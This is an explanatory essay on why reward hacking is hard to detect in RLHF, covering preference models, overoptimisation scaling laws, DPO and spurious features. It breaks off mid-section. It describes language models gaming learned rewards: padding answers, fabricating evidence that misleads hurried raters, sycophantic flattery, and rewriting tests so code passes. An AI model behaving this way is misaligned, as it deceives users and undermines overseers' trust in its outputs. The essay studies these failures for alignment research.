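# Why reward hacking is hard to detect when a language model is trained on a learned model of human preferences

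## How a language model is trained on a learned model of human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising or giving advice, where people can recognise a good answer but developers cannot write down what makes it good. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly with the second model. Because the second model's predictions are imperfect, training can find answers that score well without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking. It is hard to detect because the score rises whether or not the answers are improving.

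In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then extended it to a wide range of instructions with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists alongside imitation of example answers and training on tasks with checkable results. In his account, RLHF mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

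### From one comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user rightly preferred the second answer, since Zuma left office in 2018.

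Developers start RLHF with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. This model, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Developers typically sample two answers from the policy as it trains, or from a closely related model, and a rater chooses between them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts.

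The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious than its rival, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. The preference model (most papers call it a reward model) has to infer from many such labels what raters tend to prefer. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the proxy score.

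To turn scores into predicted choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

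Training adjusts the preference model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose that early in training the model scores the Zuma answer 0.5 and the Ramaphosa answer −0.5. It then assigns a probability of 27% to the rater's choice, the Ramaphosa answer, for a loss of 1.31. If training swaps the two scores, the loss falls to 0.31.

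This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, setting the average score of answers written by their contractors to 0.

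The raters' choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their preference models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%. So a preference model predicts a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would. A single wrong prediction is weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because the rater may have made the mistake. The 2017 work on clips allowed for rater error by assuming that raters have a constant chance of choosing wrongly, however large the difference between the two clips.

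### Training the policy against the score

From here, training can run without people. The policy answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, none with human labels. If the preference model scores cautious paragraphs about Ramaphosa higher than bare names, the policy will produce cautious paragraphs more often, and probably on other questions too.

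Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π in training, and π_ref is the starting policy. The first term is the expected proxy score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). An answer that has become a hundred times as probable as it was contributes a log ratio of 4.6, which costs 4.6β. The weight β sets how much departure a point of score can buy.

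This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Training only approximates this solution, but when the penalty is weak, a modest scoring error can still cause a large change in behaviour.

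Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the preference model was trained on. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026. However, the penalty takes no account of quality, so it penalises a real improvement as much as a trick that lies equally far from the starting policy. Even with the penalty, if training goes far enough, the proxy score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

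Developers can also collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, refit the preference model and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The preference model therefore scored many answers from a policy that had supplied little of its training data.

Best-of-n sampling uses the same score but does not update the policy. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert notes that premium tiers of chatbots often use related techniques, and that researchers often include best-of-n as a baseline for RLHF. The basic problem is also easy to see here, because if the four answers are equally good, the system picks the one that the preference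 model overrates most. Drawing more answers gives the preference model more chances to overrate one badly.

### Proxy score, rater judgement and true quality

An answer can now be evaluated in three different ways, which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sets out most clearly. True quality is how well the answer does what the developers want, whether or not a rater can see it; in that study, it meant correctness. Rater judgement is how people rate the answer under their actual working conditions. In the study's reading task, they had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The proxy score is the number the preference model gives the answer, and the only one of the three that training raises directly.

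Two kinds of error can make the proxy score differ from what developers want. Model error is a gap between the proxy score and the raters' judgement, which occurs when the preference model mispredicts the raters. Rater error is a gap between the raters' judgement and true quality. Since scores have no natural zero, it is safest to treat a gap as a disagreement about which of two answers is better, or by how much.

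Many accounts merge model error and rater error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy. This gap can show that something is wrong, but not which error is responsible, and the remedy depends on that. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters should reduce model error, but it does not reduce rater error and may teach the preference model to reproduce it more faithfully. Showing a suspicious answer to the raters can expose a misprediction by the preference model, but not a mistake that the raters share.

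A careful labeller can follow every instruction and still favour an answer that the developers, or the user, would not have chosen. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. The labellers also judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted.

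### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without raising true quality, or while lowering it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. The paper proves that, across all policies that can choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy the same way or one of them rates every policy equally.

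By that standard, practically every preference model is hackable, but the definition requires only that a harmful change exists, and training might never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all. Limiting the policies can work in principle, because for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result in corrected form.

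*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy results in a lower true reward than the starting policy achieved. This sensibly excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Unlike the broader definition, it also excludes a policy that has learned to sound more authoritative while being right only as often as before. That omission is awkward for someone trying to detect hacking, because a rising score with flat quality is easy to mistake for progress.

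Four kinds of answer put that definition to the test.

When reward hacking produces gibberish, anyone who reads the output can detect it. Lambert describes policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the preference model rewards them. No rater would prefer this output, so the error is entirely in the preference model.

A padded answer is harder to classify. Suppose the reply about Ramaphosa grows by three paragraphs on the South African constitution, raters like the extra detail, and the preference model correctly predicts that they will. The model has made no error, and whether this is hacking depends on whether the extra paragraphs helped the person who asked. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over one that had only imitated human summaries. Some of that third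 may reflect better summaries, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Padding is hacking to the extent that it wins approval without adding value, which is hard to measure. If the preference model also weights length more heavily than the raters do, there is model error as well.

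Another answer might name Zuma and confidently cite an invented election result to support the claim. A hurried rater accepts it, and a preference model trained on hurried raters' judgements scores it highly. The proxy score and the rater's judgement agree, but both are wrong. This is hacking through rater error, which is hard to dispute here because the answer is factually wrong. Wen and colleagues, who found fabricated evidence of this kind in answers after RLHF, argue that an answer that exploits only the proxy does less harm than one that misleads people, because people can reject a bad answer once they recognise it.

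Whether flattery counts as reward hacking depends on what the developers mean by true quality. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. In one case that Lambert recounts, a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet received warm affirmation. If such a user rates the answer highly and the developers want only the user's approval, then score, judgement and quality all agree and no hacking has taken place. If the developers also want answers to be accurate, or to leave the user better off a week later, the same reply is hacking through rater error.

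The reply and its score are not enough to tell which of these readings is right. The formal definitions do not help either, since both take the true reward as given. Developers have to decide what they want beyond approval before anyone can say whether welcome flattery is a hack. It also matters who rates the reply, because a hired labeller may find the praise absurd even when the person it was meant for finds it moving.

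### Programmed rewards and learned scores

Some rewards are computed by a program, such as a suite of tests that a coding model's code must pass. The model can game this kind of reward too, and Wang and colleagues list rewriting the tests among the known exploits. But an investigator who finds an edited test file can point to the edit and the rule it broke.

Tests and answer checkers can also reward flawed work. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded code that passed only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate what their human evaluators tended to check. Code that passes those two tests and fails the rest fully satisfies this reward, but running the full suite, which averages 34 tests per problem, still clearly exposes the failure. Wang and colleagues also describe how a checker of final answers gives a lucky guess with made-up reasoning the same reward as a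 sound derivation.

A learned score usually contains no explicit rule that forbids padding or requires the truth. The preference model used to train InstructGPT had six billion parameters, and none of them can be read as such a rule. A padded answer with a high score has met the only specification that training used, so a developer needs some other standard to call it a hack. New judgements from raters can show where the preference model fails to match the raters, but not where the raters themselves are wrong. Finding rater errors requires an independent measure of quality, and for most open-ended questions, developers asked raters because they had no such measure.

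## What happens when the preference model's score is pushed too far

A preference model can be right about most answers and still be wrong about the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling favours answers the model overrates, so the selected answer's score is likely to be too high, even if the model's errors average out to zero over all the answers drawn.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. A firm that picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the firm's estimates are unbiased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's worth.

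### The shortfall from noise

The size of the disappointment is easy to work out in a simple case. Let an answer's score S be its quality Q plus an independent error Z. Both are normally distributed, and the error is zero on average. Then

E[Q | S = s] = m + (s − m) · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z))

where m is the average quality. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. The other 2 points are error. The error could come from the preference model, from the raters or from both, since the formula is the same in each case.

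In this example, quality still rises by half a point for every point of score. An answer that scores 8 above average is 4 above average in quality, so choosing the top scorer remains the best policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that noise of this kind makes quality rise less than the score but never makes it fall. If quality falls while the score rises, there must be another cause.

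Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards the mean. In the example, this halves every answer's distance from the mean. The forecasts become accurate, but the ranking stays the same, so the system still picks the same answer.

Shrinking scores toward the average changes which answer is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose answer A scores 4 above average, but its error has three times the variance of quality. Answer B scores 3 above average, and its error has the same variance as quality. The formula gives an expected quality of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score. An ordinary preference model outputs only the scores, so choosing by score would select A.

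Errors in the preference model's score matter when they are concentrated in the answers that training or selection favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Why quality can fall

Quality can decline as the score rises if the preference model's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Moderately high scores then mostly reflect real quality, while the very highest belong to ordinary answers that the model has greatly overrated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of quality, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. The reassuring result above therefore depends on the errors being normally distributed, or at least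 not having such heavy tails.

The other main cause is distribution shift. A preference model learns from one set of answers, and training then moves the policy towards different ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 50 to 150 words, and the longer ones in that range are better. The preference model may learn that longer answers are better at any length. If the policy then learns to write 600-word answers, they will score highly, although raters might have found them tedious.

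Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the noise effect "regressional" and the failure outside the familiar range "extremal". One of their examples of the extremal kind is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Readings on calm days would not reveal the problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, treats the noise effect as the easiest kind to correct and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

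*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the realistic case in which a preference model cannot represent the raters' judgement exactly. Fitting the model to comparisons of the starting policy's answers gives the best approximation for those answers, but a different approximation would be better once the policy has changed. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy, even with unlimited training and unlimited comparisons from the starting policy.

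They tested this by refitting the preference model during training without collecting new labels. They weighted each existing comparison by how much more likely the current policy was than the starting policy to produce those two answers. This led to better final policies than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Since the comparisons were the same, the result is good evidence that distribution shift was harming standard RLHF. But reweighting can only use answers that the starting policy produced, so it helps little if training finds an entirely new kind of answer.

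Scoring errors that affect few ordinary answers can affect most of the answers selected for high scores. Khalaf and colleagues constructed an example from 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. If those answers make up 5% of the total, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one, and best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score, will then choose one of them. When n was about 50 or more, a more cautious selection rule achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

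Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, in best-of-n sampling, expected quality must follow one of four patterns as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Rising and then falling is the familiar pattern of overoptimisation, but an imperfect score does not always produce it.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold model

An early demonstration came from Atari games, where the true score is on the screen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained an agent from scratch against it. The reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score fell sharply.

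Open-ended writing has no objective score like a game's, so measuring how its quality changes during training would require human judges. Researchers would have to collect new judgements at many points in training, with enough at each point to detect small differences. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the people with a gold model, a large preference model whose scores they treated as correct.

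"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the six-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT as the gold model, a stand-in for human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained proxy preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against them. Because they could run the gold model on any answer, they could see how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose.

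The gold score typically rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple law for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b · log d)

Here the gain is the increase in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the preference model and the amount of data. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and b sets how strongly further optimisation offsets that improvement.

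For best-of-n sampling with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain is greatest at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so the gain peaks when n is about 1,400.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
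| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

This curve is very flat near its peak. Ten answers achieve 72% of the maximum gain, and quality is almost the same with 60,000 answers as with 100. The gain does not return to zero until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. With these values, the main drawback of drawing too many answers would be wasted computation.

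Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting policy than best-of-n sampling can. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The law for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, and the gain is back to zero by d = 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

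The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, find a similar difference in efficiency. They calculated the largest possible reward gain at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while three training algorithms, including the one Gao and colleagues used, fell well short of it.

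Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula still predicted the gold score well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The proxy score was harder to model, though it rose roughly in a straight line with d.

They interpret the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score as the shortfall from noise, and the constant b as mostly the effect of distribution shift. They expect that distribution shift is the main reason the gold score fell, but they did not test this interpretation of the curves by removing one cause at a time.

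Larger preference models did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the constant a stayed about the same while b shrank, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times did not raise it at all.

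Overoptimisation differed little between the two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Their law also suggests why collecting fresh comparisons during training helps. Suppose developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and refit the preference model before each one. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the final gain is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gain of 1.2 and four rounds give 4. These assumptions are generous, and Gao and colleagues left the experiment to others. Even on these assumptions, new rounds don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes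 from noise.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Someone who saw only this prompt could conclude that optimisation hurts or that it helps, depending on the n at which they stopped.

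### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the result, but they did not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL divergence allowed, the attainable gain grows roughly as

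√(min{log M, K})

So there are two limits, and the smaller one decides.

The limit from the KL budget is the easier one to derive. Suppose the quality of the starting policy's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting that distribution up by g produces a KL divergence of g²/(2σ²). With a budget of K, the gain is therefore at most σ√(2K), so doubling the maximum gain requires four times the budget.

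Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that this square-root relationship is exact for normally distributed rewards but only an upper limit for a wider class. They also show that, for any reward distribution, a policy that perfectly optimises a reward with KL penalty β increases that reward by exactly β times the sum of two KL divergences, one measured from the trained policy to the starting policy and one in the opposite direction. The square root is therefore a useful approximation, but real rewards can depart from it. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions were somewhat lopsided.

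The limit from the data follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the theoretical model they provide no information about any others. Even someone who ranked those 2M answers perfectly could do no better than pick the best of them. The best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, because exceptional answers are rare. Aouad and colleagues allow for the fact that only some answers are relevant to a given prompt, which lowers the limit further. They also construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

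To test the law, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then evaluated each proxy model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached.

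For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The pattern also held for the larger proxies and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. When noise reversed about a third of the gold model's labels, the fits were slightly worse, at 95% to 96%.

The evidence that returns diminish steeply is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, almost as much as √(log M), and fit marginally better than √(log M) when labels were noisy. Each fit used only ten proxy models, and the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

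Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would make it about 40% larger, and another 40% increase would take about 60 billion comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured improvement may not be exactly 40%. Still, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will probably reduce overoptimisation only slowly.

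The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the budget is smaller than this, the developer doesn't use all the information in the comparisons. Raising it further brings no more improvement and may make the model worse.

### Why an ideal score would level off

Aouad and colleagues' theory and Gao and colleagues' experiments give different results because they use different proxies. In the theory, quality levels off when the data runs out, while in the experiments it fell.

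The theory uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its posterior mean, which is the quality one should expect given all the comparisons and correct prior beliefs about how quality is distributed. In the noise example, the answer that scored 4 above average has a posterior mean 2 above average. If the comparisons provide no information about an answer, the proxy gives it the average score, so there is no reason to pick it over a typical one.

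With such a proxy, a policy's expected quality equals its expected proxy score, regardless of how the policy uses the comparisons. A larger KL budget adds policies to choose from without removing any, so the best available proxy score cannot fall, and therefore neither can expected quality. Both level off once the comparisons provide no more information.

An ordinary preference model has no such guarantee. It scores every answer, including kinds that no rater has compared, and nothing in its training pulls the scores for those kinds back to the average. If it overrates some of them, stronger optimisation will tend to make the language model produce them more often, and quality can drop.

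Aouad and colleagues' law describes how high the gold score can get, but not how steeply it falls after the peak. Their measurements have the same limit because they used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to guess where to stop.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model replaces the raters in these experiments, so the gap between proxy and gold scores is model error. The experiments don't model rater error, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

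Suppose raters tend to believe confident answers with invented evidence. A gold model that imitated them perfectly would reward such answers too, and so would a good proxy. As training made the policy more convincing and less accurate, both scores would rise, and the experiment would record an improvement. If the gold model were a faithful copy of the raters, its score would peak where their approval did, but correctness could peak much earlier.

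The riddle shows how far a gold score can be from true quality. Gao and colleagues' gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". By the gold score, drawing 30,000 answers produced a better result than drawing ten, even though it produced a wrong answer.

A gold model can also make a proxy's error look smaller than it is. Gao and colleagues built their proxies and gold model on the GPT-3 architecture, and they acknowledge that preference models tend to be correlated. A proxy and a similar gold model may share a mistake that people would not make, and the gold model would then score that mistake as quality. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce this problem, but they too have not yet tested their law with human preferences or actual policy training.

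The policies of 2022 were also weak. Gao and colleagues doubted that theirs could deliberately manipulate a preference model, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for policies that can. Their exact constants are therefore a poor guide to a current system. The general mechanism does not depend on those constants, because an optimiser can find answers that the preference model overrates even when the policy is not deliberately manipulating it.

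### The same curve without a separate preference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate preference model, which may be the weak point, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning.

DPO rests on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which gives the best policy for any set of scores. Rearranging it gives the score in terms of the policy:

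r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can put the remaining expression into the usual loss for preference models and train the policy directly. In effect, the policy becomes its own preference model, and an answer's implicit score is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability.

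Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

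All three methods showed the familiar rise and then fall in win rate as the policy moved further from its starting point. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest models overoptimised almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods, and its largest model showed little or none.

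Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a curve of the same form as their best-of-n law fitted about equally well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for any particular formula. GPT-4's verdicts are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, though GPT-4 was not used in the training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) still treats overoptimisation as a known weakness of DPO that can leave a model worse than it was before training.

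This happens even though DPO never uses a preference model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when the two are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts nearly everything on C.

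A real prompt has a vast number of possible answers, and almost all of them are in C's position. Rafailov and colleagues used a small artificial task to test whether training drifts towards such answers. A policy chose a sequence of actions, and the data contained a single comparison between two sequences. Policies trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC all gave substantial probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data.

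## Which errors of preference models get exploited, and where they come from

As the Ramaphosa example showed, a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. A preference model may therefore reward a spurious feature, a trait that accompanies preferred answers without making them better. Such a model can predict raters' choices well until training produces answers that have the trait but few of the qualities raters value.

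### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs, each containing one correct and one wrong answer. They pick the correct answer 80% of the time and pay no attention to length. In 950 of the pairs, the correct answer is the longer one.

A preference model that gives credit only for correctness predicts 800 of the 1,000 choices. One that gives credit only for length predicts 770, including 760 of the ordinary pairs and 10 of the 50 in which the correct answer is shorter. With the best possible settings, their average losses are 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every answer an even chance.

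Raters would prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one 20% of the time. The first model predicts 20%, while the second predicts 77%. Only 50 pairs in the data make this comparison, so the error barely affects the second model's overall accuracy. But a policy trained against the second model would learn to write long answers whether or not they were right, and long wrong answers, which are rare in the data, could become its usual output.

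If the correct answer were longer in all 1,000 pairs, the two models would fit the data equally well, as would any model that split the credit between correctness and length. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this sort of ambiguity does not depend on sample size.

If the data contain some exceptions, a large enough sample should teach the preference model to favour correctness, but only if the model can recognise a correct answer. Length is easy to measure, whereas judging correctness may take knowledge that the model lacks. When it can't tell which answer is right, favouring the longer one raises its accuracy at predicting the raters' choices in the training data from 50% to 77%, so ordinary training will teach it this bias.

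*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an early systematic study, found that irrelevant features, noisy choices and incomplete information could all make reward misidentification worse. Optimising the mistaken rewards took the policy away from the training data, where it earned a high learned reward but a low true one.

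### Which traits training amplifies

Whether training exploits a spurious feature depends on how the preference model scores the answers that the starting policy already gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact effect for a policy that perfectly optimises the usual objective. In the notation used above, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

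where g is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers to a prompt. The trait becomes more common exactly when it goes with higher values of e^(r/β).

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers flatter the user, and each scores one point higher than the rest. With β = 1, training raises the share of flattering answers to 23%. With β = 0.1, training raises it to more than 99.9%.

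Average scores don't always show whether training will increase or reduce flattery. Suppose instead that ordinary answers all score 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Flattering answers now score lower on average, and with a strong penalty of β = 10, training reduces flattery slightly, to 9.7%. But with β = 1, the few very high scores dominate and flattery rises to 39%, although a developer who compared only the averages would expect it to fall.

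Raters enter this formula only through the scores. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that training can amplify a trait that accompanies quality, even when the judges do not favour the trait itself.

### From small skews to strong preferences

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues looked for such traits in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of comparisons used to train many leading open preference models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won only 54.4% of the time.

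They then tested four preference models trained on this collection. A language model rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness, then rewrote them again to remove that trait. Both versions had therefore been rewritten by the model and differed mainly in the trait. For each trait, people judged 100 of these pairs, with three judgements per pair.

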